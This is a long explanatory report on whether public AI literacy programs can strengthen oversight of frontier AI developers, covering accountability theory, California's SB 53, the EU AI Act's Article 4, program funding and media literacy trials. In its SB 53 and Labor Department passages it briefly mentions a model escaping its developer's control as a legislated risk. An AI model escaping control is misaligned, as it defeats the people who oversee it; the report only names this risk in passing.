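# Can Public AI Literacy Programs Improve Collective Oversight of Advanced AI?

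## What would AI literacy have to do to improve oversight of advanced AI?

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills that let a person understand, use and judge AI systems and take part in decisions about them. Researchers began to define it systematically around 2020, and governments, schools and AI companies now pay for programs that teach it to the public. Many of these programs aim to make workers more productive and users more careful. Some supporters also hope that a public that understands AI will hold the few companies that build the most capable systems accountable. Whether that hope is reasonable depends partly on what people learn and partly on what happens afterward.

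### Three kinds of AI literacy

AI literacy has no agreed definition, as *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) notes, and researchers still argue about its scope. A common starting point is *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020), which reviewed 150 documents, from conference papers to university syllabi. It described AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. It listed 17 competencies, such as recognizing which devices use AI and knowing that training data shapes a system's results. A person can be AI literate without knowing how to write code. *AI Literacy* (Ng and colleagues, 2021) drew on 18 articles and identified four aspects: knowing and understanding AI, using it, evaluating it, and dealing with the ethical issues it raises.

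Neither list includes influencing decisions about AI. Long and Magerko did have policy in mind, since they warned that popular misconceptions can lead to misdirected regulation, and they put accountability among the ethical issues a learner should be able to describe. But a learner who can describe a dispute about accountability may still not know which office takes complaints.

It helps to separate three kinds of AI literacy. The first is functional literacy, the ability to use AI tools effectively. In a February 2026 framework for employers and training providers, the US Department of Labor suggests that beginners start with routine tasks such as drafting emails. The worker tells the tool who the reader is and what tone to take, then refines the draft with follow-up instructions. The second is evaluative literacy, the ability to judge the tools' output and resist its errors and deceptions.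 The department wants workers to check the draft against trusted sources for false claims, outdated references and made-up information.

Civic literacy is knowing who makes decisions about AI, what rights people have, and how to influence those decisions. In Day of AI's *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, a school unit of four to five hours, pupils study cases such as biased hiring systems and compare two data-use policies. They then design a one-week advocacy plan and pitch it to classmates in 60 seconds. The example is modest because pupils aim their plans at their own school and community rather than at AI companies.

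Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, draw nearly the same distinctions under the names contextual use, critical interrogation and participatory governance, and argue that existing frameworks neglect participatory governance most. They found no substantive treatment of it in the four frameworks they examined: the Department of Labor's, one from Pennsylvania State University, one from UNESCO (the UN's education and culture agency), and one from the European Commission and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. They blame the interests of AI makers, who they say typically write the curricula. That explanation fits these four frameworks badly, since public bodies and a university produced them.

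### Advanced AI

Oversight of advanced AI, also called frontier AI, covers only the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies build, including models they have not released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis involving more than 100 independent experts, defines "general-purpose" models as those that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. It defines a large frontier developer as one whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

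The dangers the legislators had in mind are hardly visible in everyday use. The act covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model gave expert help with a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. Someone with excellent evaluative literacy can catch a chatbot inventing a legal citation, but can't use that skill to find out whether the company tested the model for weapons knowledge or what an unreleased model did in an internal trial. For that, citizens depend on disclosure by the company or on an intermediary, meaning a body that examines developers on the public's behalf, such as a regulator, an independent evaluator, a court, a newsroom or an advocacy group.

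Even specialists have limited evidence about advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which capabilities improve quickly while evidence about risks emerges slowly. Regulating too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting too long may leave people exposed. Teaching cannot remove that difficulty, so a well-taught public would be as uncertain as its teachers on many questions about advanced AI.

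### Holding a developer to account

Collective oversight covers the ways a public, directly or through institutions, learns what AI developers do, demands reasons, and imposes consequences. These parts correspond to an influential definition of accountability by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct and justify it, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

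This definition excludes much of what people loosely call accountability. Publishing documents is not enough by itself, because no particular forum has to scrutinize them. Consultation does not qualify either, because it gathers opinions before a decision, whereas an account comes after the conduct. Bovens also requires that consequences be possible, although the forum may never impose any, and they can be as informal as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum itself does not need the power to punish. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

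Bovens had in mind public bodies, to which voters have indirectly delegated power. Voters haven't delegated power to AI companies, so a company's duty to explain itself must have another basis, which may be legal or, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* allows, moral or practical. SB 53 creates a legal duty. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary company commitments into something officials can monitor and enforce.

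The act fits Bovens's scheme fairly well, with the state rather than the citizen as the main forum. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and violations carry civil penalties. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, which is useful for Californians to know and which they would not learn from practice with chatbots. The public cannot read the companies' incident reports, however, because the act exempts those reports from the state's public records law.

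Citizens have other ways in, and these differ in how much force they carry:

- **Voting** can remove the people who make AI policy. A vote covers every issue at once, though, so it bears on AI only if voters give AI enough weight.
- **Contacting representatives** is cheaper and more specific, and representatives can ignore it.
- **Consultations** take detailed comments. The one on the European Union's AI Act drew more than 400 responses, Lund and Teel report, from civil society organizations, academic institutions and affected communities. In Bovens's terms this is participation, with no duty on anyone to justify the result.
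- **Lawsuits** need only a few people and can stop a practice outright. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia, in *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, cite a challenge that led the British Home Office to drop a discriminatory algorithm.
- **Workplace and consumer pressure** can hurt a company directly, when staff organize or customers leave.
- **Citizens' assemblies** are groups that organizers select by lottery to mirror the population. Their members learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations, which governments can usually decline.

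### From a lesson to a developer's conduct

For a literacy program to improve oversight by the route its supporters have in mind, seven things have to happen:

1. The program reaches people, including those who were not already following the subject.
2. They learn something, and something relevant. A course on writing better prompts can succeed completely and leave its students no wiser about who regulates AI.
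3. The learning lasts. Memory fades, and the facts also move. In 2020 Long and Magerko listed creativity and knowledge transfer among the areas where humans mostly outdid AI, and a student who had memorized that list would now underestimate the technology.
4. It changes what people want from developers and governments, or at least makes their wishes firmer and better founded.
5. They act on what they want, through one of the channels above.
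6. Institutions respond with a law, an investigation, a ruling or a budget.
7. Developers change their conduct, beyond their paperwork.

The chain can fail at any step, and modest losses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven steps has an 80 percent chance of succeeding once the previous ones have succeeded. The whole chain then succeeds about 21 percent of the time. At 90 percent a step, it succeeds a little under half the time. Evidence that a course raises test scores therefore settles very little about oversight, as does a poll in which most people favor regulation, because each bears on only one step.

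Improvement in oversight should be judged by whether developers have to answer to people who can understand the answer and act on it. Bovens observes that forums often approve of what they examine and sometimes reward it. A public that learned a great deal about AI and concluded that a developer was behaving well would be overseeing that developer just as much as a hostile public would. Support for any particular law is therefore a poor measure of improvement.

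People can also bypass much of the chain. In 2020 British pupils and their families protested against an algorithm that had set A-level grades, which many pupils needed for their university places, and the government abandoned it. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia offer the reversal as an example of what literacy can achieve, but a simpler explanation is that the pupils protested because they had seen their grades. Personal harm, a scandal or a trusted campaigner can move people to act even if they have never taken a course.

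Action doesn't have to involve many people, either. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Civil society, labor and AI safety groups supported it, along with one frontier developer, Anthropic. Business groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it. A program that prepared a few hundred people to work in such organizations might improve oversight more than one that gave millions a slightly better understanding of machine learning.

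Sometimes the possibility of public scrutiny is enough to change behavior, even if the public hardly acts. Bovens describes how school inspectors in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom put their reports on individual schools online. He found little evidence that many parents used the reports to complain or change schools, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. But inspectors had already visited the schools, and those inspections did not depend on how much parents knew.

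### Where people disagree

Supporters of AI literacy regard it as a foundation of democratic control. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia argue that without it, science fiction and company marketing shape how people understand AI and narrow the choices they think they have. Their evidence that literacy leads to civic action comes from a media literacy program that strengthened teenagers' intention to take part in civic life, and they only suppose that AI literacy would do the same. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* (2026) goes further and recasts accountability as mutual understanding instead of top-down enforcement, which leaves out the consequences that Bovens considers essential to accountability.

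Critics see AI literacy programs as a distraction from regulation. They argue that teaching individuals to cope with AI costs companies little and gives governments a reason to put off making rules. They worry about statements like the one from the Department of Labor that workers "remain responsible" for what they produce with AI tools.

Advocates of deliberation doubt that mass teaching can go deep enough. They would rather choose a small group by lottery, give its members time and access to experts, and submit the group's recommendations to the government. But such groups often have no way to impose sanctions, as Bovens says of public panels generally.

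A fourth camp thinks institutions matter more than public knowledge, because somebody must have the legal authority to inspect developers, demand answers and impose penalties. Some advocates of literacy accept much of this. *Comprehensive AI Literacy* (Tadimalla, Cary and colleagues, 2025) argues that schools should teach critical judgement about AI, and also calls for oversight councils, transparency requirements and procedures for contesting automated decisions. The two sides still disagree about whether voters must understand AI before legislators will create a strong regulator, or whether the public will have little worth knowing about developers until a regulator can force them to disclose information.

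## What do current AI literacy programs teach, and who pays for them?

Most AI literacy programs running in late 2026 are short and free, and they mainly teach people to use AI tools well. Governments fund some and technology companies fund others, and in Canada both have funded the same course.

### Canada's national program

Canada's federal government launched its National AI Literacy Initiative on September 9, 2026, and chose the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), one of the country's three national AI institutes, to write and deliver the courses. The budget is 13 million Canadian dollars, according to Cole (2026), in *Minister says Canada's national AI literacy training will go live next month*. The initiative has three parts:

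- **College and university students** can take a free three-hour online course on how AI tools work, how to apply them ethically in their own subject, and the digital skills employers want.
- **School teachers** get six online chapters with classroom materials. Amii scheduled the first for September 21 and the rest for later in the fall.
- **The general public** gets a 90-minute course. Amii set December 4 for its launch through community organizations, whose feedback will shape a free online version in English and French.

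Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada expects the programs in Canada's National AI Literacy Initiative to reach up to a million students and more than 50,000 teachers (*Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative*, 2026). If they met both targets and reached nobody else, the budget would come to about $12 a learner. That can pay for a good online course but not much discussion with an instructor.

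Amii (2026) describes the public course as a plain-language guide to how AI works, where it is useful, and how to recognize risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. In *Q&A* (Cole, 2026), Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, said that the student course leans toward workforce readiness and the public one toward "the civic side." Yet Amii's description mentions no lesson on who regulates AI or where to complain about it. The minister responsible, Evan Solomon, wants people to "decide where AI belongs in their lives," which leaves out collective decisions such as where AI belongs in a hospital or a benefits office.

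Cole describes the training as central to the Canadian government's efforts to increase AI adoption and trust in AI. A course can raise trust by giving people good grounds for it, but a ministry that wants more adoption has little reason to use any of the 90 minutes to teach people how to object.

In August 2023 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research launched a free course with a more political purpose, to promote public engagement on AI policy and regulation (Got, 2023, *CIFAR launches free course to boost Canadian AI literacy*). Its announced content was terminology, applications and ethical risks, much the same as in courses without that purpose.

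### The United States

In March 2026, the US Department of Labor and Arist, an education technology company, launched a text-message course on AI for American workers. Anyone who texts "READY" to 20202 gets a lesson of about ten minutes each day for a week. The course is based on the department's own AI literacy framework, and its lessons include "How to Talk to AI" and "Put AI to Work For You." Each lesson combines a short explanation with multiple-choice questions and a challenge that uses a product such as Udio's AI music generator, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOL's AI-Ready Initiative Gains Early Traction with Nationwide Rollout*.

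The department designed the course for beginners who are "a little fearful of or unsure about AI," as quoted in Axios' *Labor Department launches AI literacy course* (2026). The lesson on generative AI advises them to "think less sci-fi robot plotting for world domination" and more tireless digital assistant. The joke probably helps people who have never used a chatbot, but it also makes light of one of the dangers that SB 53 covers, a model escaping its developer's control.

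The US federal government relies on grants to support AI education in schools and universities. In April 2026, the US Department of Education (2026) adopted AI as a priority that the education secretary can attach to the department's discretionary grant competitions. Bailey (2026) notes in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority* that this is neither a mandate nor a new program. The department's original proposal listed AI literacy in teaching, more computer science courses, and professional development for teachers. One higher-education competition set aside $50 million for AI, according to MeriTalk's *AI takes center stage in new federal education grants*. Colleges could also win that money for projects that use AI to improve teaching, so some of it may pay for tools that don't teach students about AI.

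### Finland and the European school framework

Finland's Elements of AI is older than any of these. The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor released the free online course in 2018, initially aiming to teach one percent of Finns the basics. The Finnish government later paid for translations into the EU's official languages. Its six chapters cover what AI is, how it solves problems, its real-world uses, machine learning, neural networks and the implications for society. A student who finishes it will have learned much more about how AI works than the American text course teaches, but little about chatbots, since Elements of AI came out more than four years before ChatGPT.

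In May 2025, the European Commission and the OECD published a draft AI literacy framework for schools, with 22 competences in four groups: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. The framework is for education ministries and curriculum writers, so pupils benefit only where a country or school adopts it. Adoption may speed up because the OECD plans to include media and AI literacy in PISA 2029, its international test of 15-year-olds. Governments follow their PISA rankings and tend to teach what the test covers.

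### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

The European Union also made AI literacy a legal duty. Article 4 of the AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, covered providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work. Both had to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operated the systems on their behalf, such as contractors. For example, a bank that used AI to screen loan applications had to take steps to ensure that its loan officers understood the system.

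On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed removing that duty from companies in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) compares the two wordings. Under the new one, the Commission and the member states "shall encourage" companies to train their people, but companies would not be required to do so.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on March 13, 2026 and kept most of the Commission's proposal (Niestadt, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Parliament rejected the change to Article 4. It voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, to require companies to help improve their staff's AI literacy (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). It also wanted the Commission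 and member states to support AI literacy in the wider population. The restored duty was weaker than the original. Parliament added that companies need not guarantee a particular level of literacy for any individual (law.co.il, *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act*, 2026).

The final text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people as before. They should take account of what those people already know, where they use the system, and on whom. The regulation removes the words "ensure" and "sufficient level" but keeps the disclaimer about individuals. The Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on the act, must recommend common objectives. The reason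 given in the preamble for the change is that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* concludes that companies now face less risk if an employee knows too little about AI. However, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a company's duty of care, especially if someone suffers harm, and advises companies to keep records of their training.

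None of this covers the general public. Parliament's clause on the wider population did not make it into the new Article 4. The act's definition of AI literacy includes "affected persons," the people on whom others use AI, but no article requires anyone to teach them. For example, a bank must train its loan officers but not its loan applicants. The Commission supports a collection of good literacy practices. Data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI* promotes the collection but, despite its title, invites organizations to use it to improve their own literacy.

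The Article 4 duty also does little for oversight of advanced AI. A company that builds a frontier model must support its own employees' AI literacy, though they probably need it less than almost anyone. Better-informed employees might notice more problems, but the duty gives outsiders no access to what those employees know.

### Company money

Canada's student course began with money from Google. Its charitable arm, Google.org, gave Amii $5 million for a program that runs until 2028 and originally aimed to reach 125,000 students a year at 25 institutions. The grant covers curriculum development, research, management of the network of colleges, and travel to Amii's annual AI conference. The program's introductory module is now the federal student course, with government funding until 2031, according to Amii's *AI Workforce Readiness*. Google Canada also announced a $13 million AI Opportunity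 Fund in summer 2025, which it hopes will give two million Canadians AI skills, Thomas (2025) reported in *Amii Builds on Workforce Readiness Initiative*. The federal government is spending the same amount on its whole initiative.

In the United States, AI companies support teacher training through a union. In July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers announced a National Academy for AI Instruction, which aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years. Microsoft promised $12.5 million, OpenAI promised $10 million, including $2 million in kind, and Anthropic gave $500,000 for the first year. The $23 million total comes to less than $60 a teacher. The union has a say in the teaching, which it would not have if teachers took the companies' own courses, but the academy depends on firms that want schools as customers.

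OpenAI also teaches the public directly. In September 2026 its training arm, OpenAI Academy, and OATS, a technology program for older people from the membership organization AARP, announced free ChatGPT workshops for 1,000 older adults in ten American communities. According to Newsroom America, the workshops cover everyday tasks and scam prevention. Scam prevention is a valuable kind of evaluative literacy because criminals often target older people. The rest of the workshop content is training in how to use OpenAI's own product.

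Much larger sums go to job retraining. RAISE US, a nonprofit founded by a former commerce secretary and a former governor of Indiana, started in June 2026 with more than $500 million for education and training, Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace*. Its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. It aims to help workers displaced by AI find new careers, so little of the money is likely to fund civic AI literacy.

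Company money is probably only part of the reason these programs contain so little civic content. Governments that want faster adoption, like companies that want customers, have reason to teach people to use AI but little reason to teach them to challenge it.

### What the syllabuses contain

The Department of Labor's framework is the easiest syllabus to classify because it gives 25 example units in five areas. By a reasonable count, 16 are functional, nine are evaluative and none is civic. Some units could go in either of the first two groups, but moving them would still leave no civic units. For example, a lesson on how developers train a model, counted here as functional, also helps people judge its output. The closest to civic are a unit that teaches workers how to report misuse and one on the human decisions behind every system's data and goals.

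A subscription to Amii's paid platform costs $139 a year and includes 12 hours of teaching. Two of the platform's four courses have "governance" in their titles. One is for "organizational leaders," and the other covers ethics and risk. Judging by the titles, governance here mostly means a manager's control of AI inside an organization, which is useful but differs from a citizen's influence over AI companies.

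| Program | Functional content | Evaluative content | Civic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Labor framework, 25 units | 16 units, such as writing prompts and automating data entry | 9 units, such as checking facts and finding logical errors | None |
| Canada's 90-minute public course, as Amii describes it | How AI works, everyday opportunities | Bias, misinformation and privacy risks | None described |
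| Amii's paid platform, four courses | Getting started with AI tools, AI strategy for business | Ethics and risk | None in the titles |
| Data & Society's AI Civics, planned materials | None planned as a main subject | How local institutions use AI, and its costs | Rights, school procurement, local government, collective action |

Elements of AI does not fit these categories well. Five of its six chapters explain concepts, which may support judgement without giving much practice in it. The last chapter raises social questions but is not a guide to political action. Lund and Teel noted a similar gap in the Commission and OECD framework. Schools can teach civic content, as the Day of AI unit does with its advocacy plans, but these national programs have not made it a priority.

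### AI Civics

Data & Society's *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026) proposes a program modeled on school civics, which covers people's rights and the workings of government. The program would teach people which decisions about AI they can influence and how. Data & Society, an American research institute, announced the initiative, called AI Civics, on February 9, 2026 and plans to run it through 2029.

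It intends to write the materials with local partners. For example, it might work with a library system on a guide for patrons to how their local government uses AI, or with parents and students on an explanation of how a school district buys software and how to get the policy changed. It will publish the materials online for anyone to reuse, run free webinars, and train people to teach others.

Its evidence that people want this comes partly from a series of public events it held with the New York Public Library in fall 2025. Many in the audience were anxious about AI, including daily users, and many asked how they could act together. But people who go to a library event called "Understanding AI" are more engaged than most, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how many others would come.

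The methods it recommends mostly reach organizations that use AI, such as employers and school districts. A parent who persuades a district to drop an AI tutoring program has exercised real control over AI, but the developer of the underlying model may hardly notice. Local permits for data centers are the main exception, because the biggest developers need enormous computing power and have to build data centers somewhere. Residents who learn how planning hearings work could therefore delay a frontier developer's expansion, but a hearing about land, water and electricity prices will not reveal how the company tests its models.

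### What the programs measure

The programs mostly track how many people they reach. Canada's targets are numbers of students and teachers. When Cole asked Linke what the benchmark was for an "AI literate" Canadian, Linke had no specific metric and said the team keeps using the word "agency." Amii reports that it has trained more than 6,600 teachers and distributed more than 184,000 learning kits to schools. It also says the 61 colleges and universities in its network "represent" more than 900,000 students, a figure that appears to include everyone enrolled at those institutions, even students who never opened the course.

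A week after the American text course began, the Department of Labor reported "tremendous positive feedback" to GovCIO Media & Research but gave no figures for enrollment or completion. The lessons' quizzes could show whether people learn anything, at least on the day of the lesson. In the EU, the Bundesnetzagentur suggests that companies record the type, content and length of their training and who took part. It also recommends regular evaluation, but companies can choose their own method and need no outside certificate.

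PISA 2029 should provide better evidence, with comparable test scores from large samples of pupils in many countries. But it will measure what 15-year-olds can do in a test, several years before most of them can vote.

No program described here has announced that it will measure civic action, such as whether people later contact a representative, respond to a consultation or file a complaint. Even Data & Society, which wants people to do these things, set no target when it launched AI Civics. Measuring civic action would not be expensive. Canada's public course starts with selected community organizations before it opens to everyone, so Amii could ask people in early and late communities the same few questions six months later. If it assigned the starting dates by lottery, the difference between the groups would be a fair estimate of the course's effect.

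## Do media literacy programs help people resist misinformation?

National AI literacy programs have published almost nothing on what their students remember, so the closest large body of evidence comes from the older field of media literacy education. Media literacy is the ability to find, analyze, judge and create media messages. Since 2016, many schools, charities and social media companies have taught it as a defense against misinformation, meaning false or misleading information. Checking a health rumor against a reliable source takes much the same skill as checking a chatbot's draft, so these lessons are a fair guide to evaluative literacy, but not to civic literacy, which few of them teach.

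In most of the dozens of experiments on media literacy lessons, people got better at recognizing false claims, at least on the day of the lesson. A few courses have produced gains that lasted for months.

### The average effect

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments. Because the experiments use different tests, researchers first convert each result into an effect size, the difference a lesson makes, measured in standard deviations (written d or g). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

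*Media Literacy Interventions* (Jeong, Cho and Hwang, 2012) averaged the effects of 51 programs and found d = 0.37. That average covers much more than misinformation, since it combines knowledge of the media with attitudes, self-confidence and behavior. The programs also date from three decades when few people worried about viral false news.

*Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (2024) combines 49 experiments with 81,155 participants and reports an average effect of d = 0.60. The lessons reduced belief in misinformation (d = 0.27) and sharing of it (d = 1.04). They also improved discernment, which is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones (d = 0.76). Another synthesis, of 33 studies with 36,256 participants, looked only at how people rate the credibility of fake news and found an average effect of g = 0.53, with a confidence interval from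 0.29 to 0.78.

The largest of these numbers is the most suspect. It is odd that a lesson that only slightly reduces people's belief in false stories would make them much less willing to share them. A likely explanation is that researchers usually ask people what they would share, and people who have just had a lesson on misinformation can guess the right answer.

Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025), in *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis*, took a different approach. They reviewed 80 experiments published up to the end of 2022 and counted how often the lessons changed each outcome:

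| What the researchers measured | Better | No significant change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging false information | 40 | 11 | 0 |
| Judging true information | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Discernment between the two | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Intention to share or endorse misinformation | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Beliefs about the topic | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| Attitudes toward the topic | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Intentions to act, such as getting vaccinated | 4 | 6 | 0 |
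| Actual behavior | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Counts like these ignore the size of each effect, and a small experiment can miss a real effect. Even so, the results are weaker for outcomes further from what the lesson taught. Most lessons helped people spot a false claim, but fewer than half changed what people believed about the subject. Psychologists call part of this problem the continued influence effect. For example, a person can accept that a frightening story about a vaccine is false and still be wary of the vaccine.

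### Why the averages probably flatter

Of the 80 experiments that Droog and colleagues reviewed, 65 tested people immediately after the lesson, and only 13 measured longer-term effects. An average over such experiments mostly describes what people can do soon after a lesson.

The tests also closely matched the lessons. In 66 of the experiments, the lesson taught only how to detect misinformation, and most researchers then tested detection. Someone who has just learned six manipulation tricks will do well on headlines that use those six, but real misinformation isn't limited to them.

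Sixty-five of the experiments took place online, among people willing to fill in surveys. The 2024 meta-analysis found stronger effects among college students than among adults from crowdsourcing platforms, who do small tasks for pay. Neither group is very representative of the public, and the people who most need media literacy lessons may be the least likely to take part.

The averages could be inflated further if studies with disappointing results went unpublished. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, raises this possibility for literacy teaching. Registering a study's plan in advance makes it harder to hide a disappointing result, but researchers had done this for only 22 of the 80 experiments.

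Trials outside the laboratory give some idea of the exaggeration, since they found much smaller gains in discernment than the 0.76 standard deviations in the meta-analysis. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of 0.12 to 0.15 from a four-minute video in Côte d'Ivoire. A list of tips in India produced a gain of 0.11.

### Short tips

In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) gave people a short list of tips for spotting false news, of the kind Facebook has shown its users. They then asked people to rate the accuracy of mainstream and false headlines. The tips widened the gap between the two ratings by 26.5 percent in the United States and by 17.5 percent in a well-educated online sample in India.

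The 17.5 percent gain in the Indian online sample equals 0.11 standard deviations, a small effect, because the gap between belief in mainstream and false news was modest to begin with. The tips also slightly lowered belief in mainstream news. The American gain was still measurable some weeks later, but the gain in the Indian online sample was not. The tips had no detectable effect when people delivered them face to face to a less educated rural population in India.

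Tips can reach millions of people at almost no cost, so even a small effect might be worth having. But tip sheets are written for people who can already search the web, compare sources and recognize a news outlet's name.

### Two trials in Bihar

Two experiments in Bihar, India's poorest state, allow a rough comparison of a short lesson with a long course. *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan 2021) tested the short lesson in an experiment with 1,224 people in the city of Gaya before the 2019 general election. Trainers visited people at home for an hour each, explained how to verify information, fact-checked four false stories with them, and gave tips on how to stop such stories from spreading. A control group got a visit with unrelated content.

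Two weeks later, the people who had taken the training were no better on average at identifying misinformation. According to Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024), people who did not support the ruling party, the BJP, got better at spotting false stories, while BJP supporters got worse, especially at recognizing false stories that favored their party. The hour of teaching did not overcome party loyalty during an election campaign, and may have provoked it.

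Badrinathan then joined Amar and two other researchers in a much bigger trial, covering 583 villages and about 13,500 students aged 13 to 18. They worked with a state agency, Jeevika, which offered the course as an official certificate program in community libraries. Only after families had agreed to take part did the researchers randomly assign villages to lessons in either media literacy or conversational English. That way students in both groups gave up similar amounts of time and had similar contact with a teacher.

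The media literacy course had four sessions of 90 minutes over 14 weeks, with homework in between:

- **Session 1** explained what misinformation is and what harm it does.
- **Session 2** covered biases, such as the habit of accepting whatever fits one's existing views.
- **Session 3** taught students to judge sources, verify claims and decide whether to share them.
- **Session 4** dealt with vaccines and with relatives who spread false stories. One student played a parent at the dinner table while another tried to disagree politely.

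In the weeks after the last session, interviewers asked the students to judge eight health stories, four true and four false. The course had covered only two of them. Students from the media literacy villages were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true stories from false ones and 0.21 standard deviations better at choosing what to share. They also relied less on alternative medicine for serious illness. The biggest change was in the belief that cow urine cures COVID-19, which fell by 0.44 standard deviations.

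About four months after the course, interviewers phoned a random subset of 2,059 students. The gain in discernment on health stories was still 0.26. The course had deliberately avoided political stories, but the gain on those that had gone viral during the 2024 election was 0.31. The interviewers also questioned one parent or guardian of each student. Those whose children had taken the course were better at judging health stories by 0.27, perhaps because the students brought handouts and homework home.

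These are the most encouraging results in the field. They come from a poor region with weak schools, the test used mostly new material, and the averages included students who missed classes. But every family had volunteered, and the researchers hired the two groups' teachers separately. The media literacy teachers included journalists and fact-checkers, so good teaching may explain part of the gain.

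### What the longer course did differently

The obvious difference is time, six hours against one. Amar and colleagues found effects only in students who attended at least two sessions, and for most outcomes only in those who attended at least three. They warn against reading much into this, because students who attend more sessions are probably more motivated. The 2012 and 2024 meta-analyses also found that programs with several sessions worked better, and Amar and colleagues cite a six-month program by Bowles and colleagues (2025) with comparably large effects.

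But almost everything else differed too. The adults in Gaya each met alone with a stranger to discuss political rumors before an election, while the students learned about health alongside classmates, from a teacher with the state's endorsement. Teenagers may also be less loyal to parties than voters are. Amar and colleagues found no sign that their course's effect varied with a household's preferred party, although they had to estimate that preference from interviews with village leaders. The trial tested the program as a package, so nobody knows which part produced the effect.

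Researchers still disagree about where to spend money. Democratic Erosion reviewed nine randomized trials in 14 countries of the Global South. Four programs worked, two had no effect, and three gave mixed results. The review found no evidence that intensive programs beat brief ones, and recommended cheap, light lessons just before events such as elections. Amar and colleagues recommend sustained courses. Their claim that every earlier program in the Global South had failed is too strong, since the review counted four successes. But none of the nine programs came close to four months of teaching, so the review could not test the kind of course they recommend.

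Cost is less of an obstacle than it might seem. Amar and colleagues estimate $4.84 a student in India, or under $1 if existing schoolteachers teach the course and one-time costs are left out. Canada's budget of about 12 Canadian dollars a learner is higher, but a teacher's hour costs far more there. Online delivery would be cheaper, but nobody knows whether the Bihar course would still work online, because it relied on discussion.

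Schoenberger reports in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that a follow-on study in Brazilian public schools will compare two ways of teaching media literacy. She also relays two worries about spreading the course: politicians who benefit from misinformation may not want the course in schools, and someone still has to find a way to teach the same lessons to adults.

### Inoculation and boosters

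Inoculation, a popular alternative to general lessons, exposes people to a weakened dose of manipulation to help them resist the real thing later. Roozenbeek, Culloty and Suiter (2022), in *Countering Misinformation*, describe it as a warning that someone is about to try to mislead you, combined with an advance refutation of the attempt. In passive inoculation people read or watch the refutation, while in active inoculation they work it out themselves, often in a game. An earlier meta-analysis that they cite found an average effect of d = 0.43 on resistance to persuasion in general.

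In the best-known game, *Bad News*, the player becomes a fake news tycoon and builds an audience with six common techniques, such as trolling and personal attacks. In several experiments, players got better at recognizing those techniques. Roozenbeek and colleagues report that the benefit lasted for several months when researchers gave players periodic reminders, or "booster shots."

A newer, less favorable test of the game, *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, December 2025), found no evidence that playing it made people better at distinguishing true from fake Indian headlines. The study used receiver operating characteristic analysis, which separates the ability to tell true headlines from fake ones from a general readiness to call everything fake. Players who only became more suspicious would identify more of the fake headlines but would not improve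 on this measure. Roozenbeek and colleagues had already warned that inoculation may work poorly when the misinformation differs too much from the examples in the treatment.

Without reminders, the effects of short lessons fade at very different speeds. In the experiments Droog and colleagues reviewed, some effects lasted five weeks or three months, and others were gone after one or two weeks. In one experiment, the benefit remained after two weeks but had shrunk by more than half.

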